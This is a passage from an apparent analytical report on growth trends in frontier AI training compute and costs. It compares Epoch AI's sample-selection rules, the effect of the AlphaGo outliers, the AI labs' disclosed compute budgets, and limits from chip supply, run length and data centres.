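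Epoch AI preferred this rule because outliers and small models affect it less and it picks out the models that people in the field would call frontier models. It also avoids a problem Cottier and colleagues raised, which is that a sample defined by distance from the trend depends on models outside the frontier. Adding a hundred small biology models to the database, for example, would not change the top ten.

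On the same data, covering 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 3.7x a year under the older distance-from-trend rule and 5.3x a year under the new one.

But tenth place means much less when few large models exist. The cost table's 2016 entries include GNMT, Google's translation system, at about $200,000, and PolyNet, an image classifier released two months later, at about $600. Both count as frontier models. Cheap models like PolyNet at the start of a series make the fitted line steeper.

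### Compute growth at the top

The 5.3x figure has a 90% confidence interval of 4.9x to 5.7x, and it hardly depends on the size of the group. Epoch AI repeated the regression for every N from 5 to 20 and got slopes between 5.15x and 5.44x. That is reassuring, but less so than sixteen independent results would be, because each group contains all the smaller ones. The regressions also measure growth over the whole period, while a forecaster mostly cares about recent years.

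Compute growth in the top ten runs slowed to 4.2x a year around the start of 2018 (somewhere between October 2016 and August 2019). Epoch AI tested for this slowdown by comparing a single straight line with a line that bends once, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. The bent line scored better in all 1,000 resamples of the data. Compute for all notable models since 2010 grew 4.1x a year, so using one rate or the other makes almost no difference to a forecast of compute.

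The 4.2x depends on two modelling choices. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and it required the two parts of the line to meet. Its appendix gives the other combinations:

| Model of the slowdown | Without the two AlphaGo systems | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Line bends | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| Line may also jump | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

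Over ten years, the highest of these rates gives about 40 times as much compute as the lowest. The column without the AlphaGo systems now looks better, because Epoch AI's revised estimate for AlphaGo Zero is lower than the estimate for JFT, an image model from the same year.

Why growth slowed is unclear. Epoch AI suggests that until about 2018 researchers were catching up with existing hardware, since their experiments were small compared with what the chips could do. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but if it is right, the growth before 2018 was a one-off and is little help in forecasting future growth.

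Epoch AI also ranked models within individual companies. Training compute for the top models grew by 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta, with wide intervals (2.5x to 10.2x for OpenAI). These models overlap heavily with the overall top ten, so they add little independent evidence. Narrowing the sample further can make the estimate useless. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, the rate was 10.9x a year, but with only five models the interval ran from 4x to 63x.

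### Cost growth at the top

Cottier and colleagues used the same rule to study training costs. They began with 276 notable models that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had compute estimates, then kept those that ranked in the top ten by compute at release. They could estimate an amortised cost for 41 of them.

| Method | Models | Yearly factor (90% interval) | OOM a year |
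|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4x (2.0x to 2.9x) | 0.38 |
| The same, without Google's chips | 22 | 3.0x (2.4x to 3.7x) | 0.47 |
| Cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5x (2.1x to 3.1x) | 0.40 |

The main estimate is that spending grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.4x. That is between the central estimates of the two 2023 anchors, which were 0.2 for large-scale systems and 0.49 for all systems. The interval around the main estimate excludes both. Ten years of growth at 2.4x a year would multiply spending by about 6,300.

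The result is robust to changes in method. Cottier and colleagues got similar growth rates with the top 3, 5 and 20 models. Changing their assumptions about how fast chips lose value, or how long developers wait before using them, changed the individual cost estimates but left the growth rate about the same. The first version of the study, which used 45 models, also found 2.4x (summarised in Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, June 2024).

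Google's chips are the exception because Google does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated what they cost the company by taking a midpoint between a manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU, which came to about $5,000 per chip for every generation. Amortised costs for models trained on these chips could be off by a factor of five, and they tend to be low. For example, Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, but its estimated cost is $30 million, against $40 million for GPT-4.

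Excluding models trained on Google's chips raises growth to 3.0x a year (the text of the paper gives 2.9x), which is close to the 2023 rate for all systems. The 22 remaining models have better price data and lie closer to their trend line, so they are the better guide to what a company that buys its chips from Nvidia will pay. But a forecast of the most expensive run anywhere has to include Google, which may get more compute for the same money.

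Cottier and colleagues used the 2.4x annual growth rate to project that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million in March 2023, which 3.8 years of growth at that rate multiplies by about 28. The high end of the interval for the growth rate moves the $1 billion date to spring 2026, and the low end moves it to late 2027. Uncertainty about GPT-4's cost matters more. If GPT-4 cost $160 million, the date moves to spring 2025, and if it cost $12 million, to spring 2028.

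### Why the current figure is 3.5x

The figure of 5x a year for compute growth on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard covers the top five language models since 2020. The figure of 3.5x a year for growth in training costs appears in a single sentence, with no uncertainty interval, sample or method. It is well above the 2.4x in the 2024 paper.

It is also higher than Epoch AI's other recent figures. *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, put historical growth in investment at 2x to 3x a year. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, give 2.4x, although doubling every eight months means growth of 2.8x a year. The title may reflect newer data. Their table of costs now contains 59 models and runs to July 2025. A line through the models released by the end of 2023 rises 2.4x a year, as in the original paper, and a line through all 59 rises about 2.7x.

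The rest of the gap probably comes from the period and the type of model. Fitting lines to different parts of Epoch AI's cost table gives these approximate growth rates:

| Models | From September 2016 | From January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2.7x (59 models) | 4.6x (38 models) |
| Language models, including multimodal ones | 3.3x (44 models) | 4.0x (33 models) |

The 4.0x estimate for language models since 2020 has a 90% range of roughly 3.1x to 5.2x, which includes the dashboard's 3.5x. The dashboard's figure is therefore about what one would expect from recent language models, while the 2.4x figure comes from a longer period that includes expensive game-playing systems near its start. The choice between a top five and a top ten probably matters less, since changing N made little difference in the earlier tests.

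Epoch AI may also have calculated the 3.5x without cost data, by dividing compute growth by the improvement in chip price-performance. That gives 3.4x with the dashboard's figure for that improvement and 3.7x with the 1.35x that Epoch AI used in its analysis of the longest training runs. If so, the 3.5x adds no evidence about spending beyond the compute estimates.

Part of the increase comes from longer runs. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by 1.4x a year since 2020 among the 38 top-five language models for which it was known. Dividing the dashboard's cost trend by 1.4 leaves 2.5x a year, compared with 2.0x for the 2024 paper, so cluster growth differs less than the headline rates do.

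Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a very long run would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs had already settled at around two months. Once run length stops growing, cost growth would fall from 3.5x to about 2.5x unless developers expand their clusters faster, so a forecaster who extends the 3.5x to 2035 is assuming that they will.

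### A small sample with gaps at the top

With a sample this small, the estimated growth rate is sensitive to the starting date. OpenAI released two versions of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, in December 2019, and the more expensive one cost about $4 million. No model in the cost table clearly exceeds that until GPT-3.5, almost three years later. If the fit for all kinds of models starts in December 2019 instead of January 2020, the growth rate drops from 4.6x to about 3.8x.

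Some individual entries also look wrong. The table lists ViT-G/14, a Google vision model from 2021, at 5.8 × 10²² FLOP and $4,000. That is about 90 times as much compute per dollar as GPT-3 a year earlier, which better chips can't explain. LUKE, also listed at $4,000, has about 30 times as much compute per dollar as GPT-3. Without these two models, growth since 2020 falls to about 4.0x for models of all kinds and 3.7x for language models. Two doubtful entries would barely affect a regression on more than 400 notable models.

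Missing cost data for the largest runs is harder to fix. The only model in the cost table released after August 2024 is xAI's Grok 4. The table has no OpenAI model after GPT-4, no Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and no Anthropic model at all. Leaving out Grok 4 lowers the growth rate for language models since 2020 only from 4.0x to 3.8x, so the trend doesn't depend on that one estimate. But the table provides almost no evidence of whether growth has changed since mid-2024.

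Compute estimates cover more models, but many are rough. Even an estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of 3, and a "likely" one by a factor of 10. Errors of that size can push a model into or out of the top ten. They also bias the selection, because a model whose compute Epoch AI has overestimated is more likely to make the list. If the errors stay about the same size over time, this bias raises the level of the trend without changing its slope. But the errors have probably grown, because developers now publish far less about their largest runs than they used to.

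Ranking runs by compute is supposed to keep small models from affecting the growth rate, but it makes that rate more sensitive to missing frontier models. The wider sample can lose several of them without much change in its growth rate. If a top five lacks the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, their places go to whichever smaller models have public estimates, and the measured growth rate can fall below the frontier's true rate without any sign of this in the data.

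## The case for forecasting from company budgets and chip supply

Companies that no longer publish details of their training runs still have to pay for computing, and publicly traded ones have to tell investors how much they spend. A forecaster can therefore estimate future spending from what the leading companies can afford and what their suppliers can build, without relying on past runs.

The argument for forecasting from company budgets and chip supply is that the limits on spending have changed. The most expensive run in Epoch AI's 2023 study cost a few million dollars, and a large technology company could have paid for one ten times bigger. A run ten times bigger than today's largest would need billions of dollars, millions of chips and enough power to run them, and some of these may not exist yet. If so, past runs, whether cheap or record-setting, are not a good guide to spending over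 the next few years.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed its finances in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI calculated on 18 November that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

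| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | – |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | about $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | about $16 billion |
| 2026 | $18.8 billion in nine months | about $50 billion planned |

Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters account of the prospectus, gives Anthropic's 2025 figure, which is three times that of 2024. The nine-month total follows from the increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from press reports, its president's testimony and documents shown to investors.

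Some of the growth in dollars reflects higher prices. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on short-term compute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the price of renting a GPU had already risen by about 30% by May.

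OpenAI has also disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which avoids this problem. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew faster, by about 17x over the two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing bills aren't fully comparable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing when customers use its models through a partner's cloud, but OpenAI did not before 2026.

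### From the total bill to the largest run

A company's compute bill also covers experiments, failed runs and inference, which means running finished models for users. Getting from the bill to the cost of the largest run takes three more numbers:

Cost of the largest run = compute bill × share spent on research and development (R&D) × share of R&D spent on final runs × largest run's share of the final runs

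Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Only about $500 million of the R&D spending paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of that was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thought had used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or 6% of OpenAI's total compute spending. Epoch AI has also used a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5, which would be 3%.

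These shares change, so spending on the largest run doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as total compute spending. OpenAI's total compute spending rose about 2.4x from 2024 to 2025, but its spending on R&D compute rose only 1.8x, to about $9 billion, because serving users took a larger share.

The opposite happened at Anthropic. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, 3.8x as much as a year earlier. At most 27% went on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Spending on training, research and internal use had grown almost fivefold. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of that money goes to final training runs.

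"Internal use" may be a large item. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If AI systems do more of the research, R&D compute can grow quickly without a larger final run.

### Experiments now cost far more than final runs

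Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Newer evidence points to a much larger gap. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so R&D compute cost about 10, 8 and 4 times as much as the final runs.

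The 2024 estimate and the new one differ partly because they measure different things. Cottier and colleagues counted the compute behind a single model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on R&D compute, including basic research and models it never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a larger share of spending than of computing operations.

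The new percentages are rough too. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, training's share of its R&D spending falls to 12.2%, although that is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the work on those models.

A developer's budget can grow while the compute used for its final training runs falls. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, even though OpenAI's R&D compute budget was rising by about 80%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Developers do this during post-training, after the model has learned from a large body of text in pre-training.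 Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods from around September 2024 made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

This saving was temporary. By one estimate Epoch AI mentions, post-training grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training, it matches pre-training after eight months. From then on, tripling post-training at least doubles the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected final runs to start growing again, and they seem to have. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 60 times the estimate for GPT-4 and implies growth of 3.5x to 4x a year since 2023.

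The formula gives a rough figure for 2026. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute, half of it on R&D, and final runs take 9.6% of that half, all its final runs cost about $2.4 billion. With MiniMax's share of 22.6%, they cost $5.7 billion. These are rental prices, which tend to be about twice the amortised cost. The lower figure is therefore about $1.2 billion in amortised cost, which fits fairly well with Cottier and colleagues' projection of a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. But the assumed shares come from 2024 and 2025, and changing only the share for final runs more than doubles the estimate.

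Using only a small share of compute for final runs also weakens the case for treating budgets as a limit. A company that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs could make its largest run several times bigger without increasing its budget, but it would have to give up experiments or take chips away from customers. Taking chips from customers would be expensive for Anthropic, which told investors that demand exceeds its compute. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers.

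### How long can training runs outgrow chip supply?

Chip supply limits every company's spending on AI chips, however it divides its budget. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year. Spending on chips has therefore grown about 1.7x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). The largest cloud companies have reported a similar rise in capital spending, about 70% a year.

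If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year in compute, their share of all the chips must double every year. At 35% of peak speed, a three-month run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the run would have occupied about 2.4% of them. If that share doubles every year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by around 2031. The LessWrong post forecasts slower growth, to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, or about 3.9x a year. At that rate, a single run would need every chip by about 2034.

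The limit will matter well before then, because no developer has access to all the chips. A run can take a growing share of the world's chips in two ways, and both eventually run out:

- **The run takes more of its developer's chips.** OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, so a run growing 5x takes up 1.25x more of it each year. A run on 480,000 H100-equivalents would have used 28% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, or 40% of Anthropic's. At 1.25x a year, it would use all of it after four to six years.
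- **The developer takes more of the world's chips.** OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, in line with recent sales, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

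After that, a company's computing power can grow only as fast as the industry's. For that computing power to keep growing 4x a year, world spending on chips and data centres would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7x, a year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

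The 2.5x rate could change. New capacity grew about 6x in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in orders. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled in computing power from the quarter before. This is only one quarter, but it is a reason not to treat 2.5x as a ceiling.

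### Run length, construction and power

Developers can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, and this has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. The limit of about nine months that Epoch AI puts on run length follows from a short calculation. A run that lasts T years has to start T years before the model's release, with the chips and methods of that time. If progress in chips and methods together has a continuous rate of g a year, then:

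Useful training done by the release date ∝ T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1 ÷ g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of algorithms and chips combined. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, or about 4x together. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Once frontier runs reach this length, around 2027 if the trend continues, further growth has to come from more chips, better chips or higher utilisation.

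The size of data centres may limit the number of chips in a training run sooner than total chip sales do. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At 35% of peak speed, all of Hyperion could do about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. If training compute per run grows 5x a year from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026, it will reach that level in mid-2028, a few months after Hyperion is due to reach that capacity. Keeping up the 5x trend would therefore probably require spreading a run across several sites, unless someone builds a much larger site by then.

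A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a site begun in December 2026 will probably open around the start of 2029. Developers also need grid connections. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. OpenAI expects growth in its power capacity to slow a little. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown 2.5x a year from 2025, down from 3x, though better chips would still make its computing power grow faster than that.

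### Money has been easier to find than expected

Anthropic's recent history suggests that AI companies won't run out of money soon, even though a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and chips in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

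Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest portion Broadcom backed. Google similarly backed about $15 billion of loans for the buildings.

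Anthropic could finance far more than its own revenue would have allowed, mainly because Broadcom and Google were willing to share the risk. Their capacity to do this is limited. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to cover the difference, but they can't finance growth from profits alone.

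A single training run is much easier to fund. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It could pay for a run costing several billion dollars many times over, but it lacks spare chips.

### Late disclosure and the influence of revenue

Forecasters usually get company figures too late. Anthropic's 2025 accounts became public only in autumn 2026. Before that, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of the company's projections, which implied $6.8 billion for compute and $9.7 billion for total costs. The compute estimate was only 7% below the figure Anthropic later filed, but the filed operating expenses were $12.65 billion, 30% more than the estimate of total costs. A forecaster choosing an anchor in 2023 would have had even less information.

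Contracts cover future spending, which makes them more useful than past accounts. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. In the year to September 2026, it spent about $21.7 billion on compute. The contracts therefore point to spending roughly 3.2 times as much over the coming year, although payments under a contract don't always fall in the same period as the expense. Any extra short-term compute would add to this.

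Spending can change even after a company signs a contract. Anthropic's largest deal for Nvidia chips, with SpaceXAI, is worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice after the initial periods expire in early 2027. Anthropic would have reason to cancel if demand for Claude fell, and to sign more deals if demand kept rising.

Beyond the next year or two, a forecast from budgets therefore depends on a forecast of revenue, which is no easier to extrapolate than training costs. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, a pace of 7.5x a year. The choice of sample matters here too, because compute spending at the two leading developers is growing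 3x to 4x a year, while spending on AI chips as a whole is growing only about 1.7x a year.

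## Why the two samples gave different growth rates

The slow growth that Epoch AI measured in 2023 among the largest systems has two possible explanations. Companies may have become less willing to multiply the cost of runs that were already expensive, which would be a good reason to forecast slow growth. Or the slow rate may have come from how researchers picked the systems, in which case it is little help in predicting what companies will spend. The choice of systems seems to account for most of the gap between the two samples' growth rates, although growth in the largest runs probably slowed somewhat around 2018.

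### A threshold that rises with the average model

Most of the 25 large-scale systems in the 2023 study came from the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, who had compared each model with others from around the same time:

Z = (log₁₀ of the model's compute − mean log₁₀ compute of its contemporaries) ÷ standard deviation of log₁₀ compute among its contemporaries

A model counted as large-scale if its Z was at least 0.76. If Z were normally distributed, about 22% of models would qualify. The paper defines a model's contemporaries as those published within two years of it, though Epoch AI later described the rule as a two-year window.

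Sevilla and colleagues also tried lower thresholds on the models from 2016 to 2022, and the results hardly changed:

| Minimum Z | Large-scale models | Yearly compute growth, large-scale | Yearly compute growth, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 2.2x | 4.0x |
| 0.60 | 26 | 2.2x | 4.0x |
| 0.54 | 32 | 2.0x | 3.5x |

The exact threshold didn't matter much, but every version was still based on a model's distance from the average. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 moved 12 models into the large-scale group and slightly reduced growth in both groups. This would happen if most of the 12 came late in the period. They would be among the smaller recent models in their new group and would have been among the bigger ones in their old group, so both trend lines would end lower.

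A threshold of this kind rises only about as fast as the average model grows. If the largest runs grow faster than that, the few early models that exceed the threshold are unusually large for their time, but later on, models much smaller than the largest runs exceed it too. This change in the mix of models makes growth look too slow.

Cottier and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared ways of picking frontier models for their 2024 cost study. Most methods gave similar growth rates, but taking the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend gave a flatter cost trend. They concluded that choosing models by distance from the trend imposes "an artificially flat floor" and leaves out many of the earlier models.

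An extreme model also raises the threshold for its contemporaries, because it increases both the mean and the standard deviation. For example, if nine models have log₁₀ compute of 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 19, 20, 20 and 21, the mean is 19 and the standard deviation is 1.15, so the threshold is 19.9 and the top three models qualify. Adding a tenth model at 23.5 raises the mean to 19.45, the standard deviation to 1.74 and the threshold to 20.8, so the two models at 20 no longer qualify. An extreme model affects a top-ten list much less, because it takes only one of the ten places.

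Using the same data, Epoch AI found that compute grew 5.3x a year under the top-ten rule and 3.7x under the old rule (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x). Over ten years, the higher rate gives about 36 times as much compute as the lower one. Compute for all notable models grew 4.1x a year, so the largest models grew more slowly than notable models overall under the old rule and faster under the new one.

Some of this difference may not be an error in the old rule, because the very small early models in a top-ten list bias its estimate in the other direction. But the comparison shows that the choice of rule alone can determine whether the gap between the frontier and other models appears to widen or narrow.

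The old rule also gave very different results for different periods. In the 2022 paper, it gave growth of only 2.3x a year for 2016 to 2022. DeepMind's AlphaGo systems came near the start of that period.

### The effect of AlphaGo

A threshold that follows the average can make the largest models appear to grow about as fast as the average. In the 2023 study they grew more slowly, so the early ones must have exceeded the threshold by much more than the later ones did.

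The AlphaGo systems caused the difference. In the 2022 data, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero, from that October, used about twice as much as Master. In Epoch AI's cost study, AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, about 5,000 times (3.7 orders of magnitude) above the trend line. It held the cost record for about four years, until the language model Megatron-Turing NLG, which cost $2.1 million. No earlier record had lasted much more than two years. PaLM, the Google language model that took the record next, was only about 50 times above the trend line.

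How long AlphaGo Zero held the compute record is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In that case, GPT-3 would have broken the record after two and a half years.

A small example shows how much a single early outlier can do. Suppose the largest run of each year costs three times as much as the year before, so that seven runs cost 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and 729. A line fitted to the logarithms of these costs rises by 0.48 OOM a year, which is 3x. Now raise the second cost a hundredfold, from 3 to 300. The slope changes as follows:

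Change in slope = (year of the changed run − mean year) × change in log₁₀ cost ÷ sum of squared distances from the mean year

If the years are numbered 1 to 7, their mean is 4 and the squared distances from it add up to 28. The slope changes by (2 − 4) × 2 ÷ 28, or −0.14 OOM a year. It falls to 0.33 OOM a year, or about 2.2x, even though six of the seven runs still fit 3x growth exactly.

| Run raised a hundredfold | Slope, OOM a year | Yearly factor |
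|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 3.0x |
| Second | 0.33 | 2.2x |
| Fourth | 0.48 | 3.0x |
| Sixth | 0.62 | 4.2x |

An unusually large training run makes growth look slower if it falls near the start of a series and faster if it falls near the end. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's series and near the start of the later ones, so it could steepen OpenAI's trend and flatten the others.

In the example, the record of 300 stands for five years, until the run that costs 729, so cost rises only 1.2x a year from one record to the next. In the real data, the record cost also rose 1.2x a year from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Minerva, at $3.27 million, in June 2022.

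Sevilla and colleagues published separate compute trends for the periods before and after December 2017, which show the same effect. Among large-scale models, compute doubled every 3.0 months up to that date and every 8.7 months afterwards. Over the whole period, it doubled every 10.7 months, which is slower than in either part. This can happen because the later trend line starts at about 10²² FLOP, far below the 3 × 10²³ FLOP where the earlier one ends.

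The 2023 study's smaller series, based on the actual Nvidia chips used, contains no AlphaGo system because DeepMind trained those on Google's chips. Costs among its six large-scale systems also grew by 0.2 OOM a year, but this doesn't rule out AlphaGo as the explanation, because the smaller series has its own early outlier. The earliest of the six is Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at an estimated $300,000 and 3.1 OOM above the trend. GNMT held the cost record in that series for about three and a half years, until GPT-3.

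### Should the outliers be left out?

In 2024, Epoch AI preferred to exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because it considered them unusual examples of modern AI training. Excluding them raises estimated compute growth at the frontier after 2018 from 3.3x to 4.2x a year. Growth over the whole period from 2010 is 5.3x a year with or without them.

Sevilla and colleagues also found no slowdown among record-setting models after September 2015, but only after excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With those two systems excluded, compute doubled every 7.5 months, and the trend line explained 93% of the variation. When they are included, the paper's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months and a trend line that explains only 66% of the variation, while its text gives a doubling time of a year.

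Exceptional projects like AlphaGo are better evidence of how far one developer may depart from the trend than of how steep the trend is, which supports leaving them out when estimating the growth rate. There is still a reasonable case for keeping them in. They matter to a forecaster who wants to know the most anyone will pay for a run, and removing data points after seeing that they spoil a trend can easily make a forecaster overconfident in that trend.

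The dispute matters less now that Epoch AI has cut its compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero by a factor of about 500. With the new figure, the system would be only about ten times above the 2023 cost trend line. This correction alone wouldn't remove the slow growth, because AlphaGo Zero is one of 25 systems. By a rough estimate based on the dates of the large-scale models, it would raise their cost growth from 0.25 OOM a year (before rounding) to about 0.3. If AlphaGo Master also needs a similar correction, growth would be nearly 0.4 OOM a year, or about 2.4x.

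### When the average system overtakes the largest

The 2023 study's two trends can't both continue for long, because the average system would overtake the largest ones. The date of the crossing depends on how quickly the gap between them was closing. In October 2015, the fitted line for large-scale systems was about 1,000 times higher than the line for all systems, at $30,000 compared with roughly $30. By mid-2022 it was only about 12 times higher, at $1 million compared with $80,000. That left a gap of 1.1 OOM, which shrinks each year by the difference between the two growth rates:

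Crossing year = 2022.5 + 1.1 ÷ (0.51 − 0.25) ≈ 2026.7

Working backwards from Epoch AI's 2030 projections, $500 million for an average system and $80 million for a large-scale one, puts the crossing at the end of 2026. The small difference comes from rounding. Both kinds of system would then cost between $11 million and $14 million. The 90% interval for growth in the large-scale group, 0.16 to 0.34 orders of magnitude a year before rounding, gives crossing dates from 2025 to 2029.

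The slow rate may still be correct for 2015 to 2022 despite the crossing, because a group that starts 1,000 times above the average can grow more slowly than the average for many years before the average catches up.

Epoch AI noticed the contradiction but still thought the slowdown was real, and noted that it matched the predictions of Cotra and of Lohn and Musser. The match is weak support, because they predicted a slowdown as runs became very expensive, while the measured rate depended heavily on two 2017 systems that cost at most a few million dollars by Epoch AI's estimates.

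The selection rule is also a reason not to extend the slow rate far into the future. Because the threshold rises with the average, large-scale systems can grow more slowly than the average only until they have used up their initial lead. After that, they must grow at about the average rate or faster. Slow growth could therefore last several decades only if the whole field slowed down, and the 2023 data showed no sign of that.

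### How much of the slowdown was real?

Better evidence for a slowdown comes from studies that used other rules to pick the largest models. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) looked at models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. (Epoch AI's summary describes them as within 10% of the record, which would be a much smaller group.) A line with one bend fitted these models better than a straight line by 32 points on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the score Epoch AI later used in its own test. Lohn counts 5 to 10 points as strong evidence.

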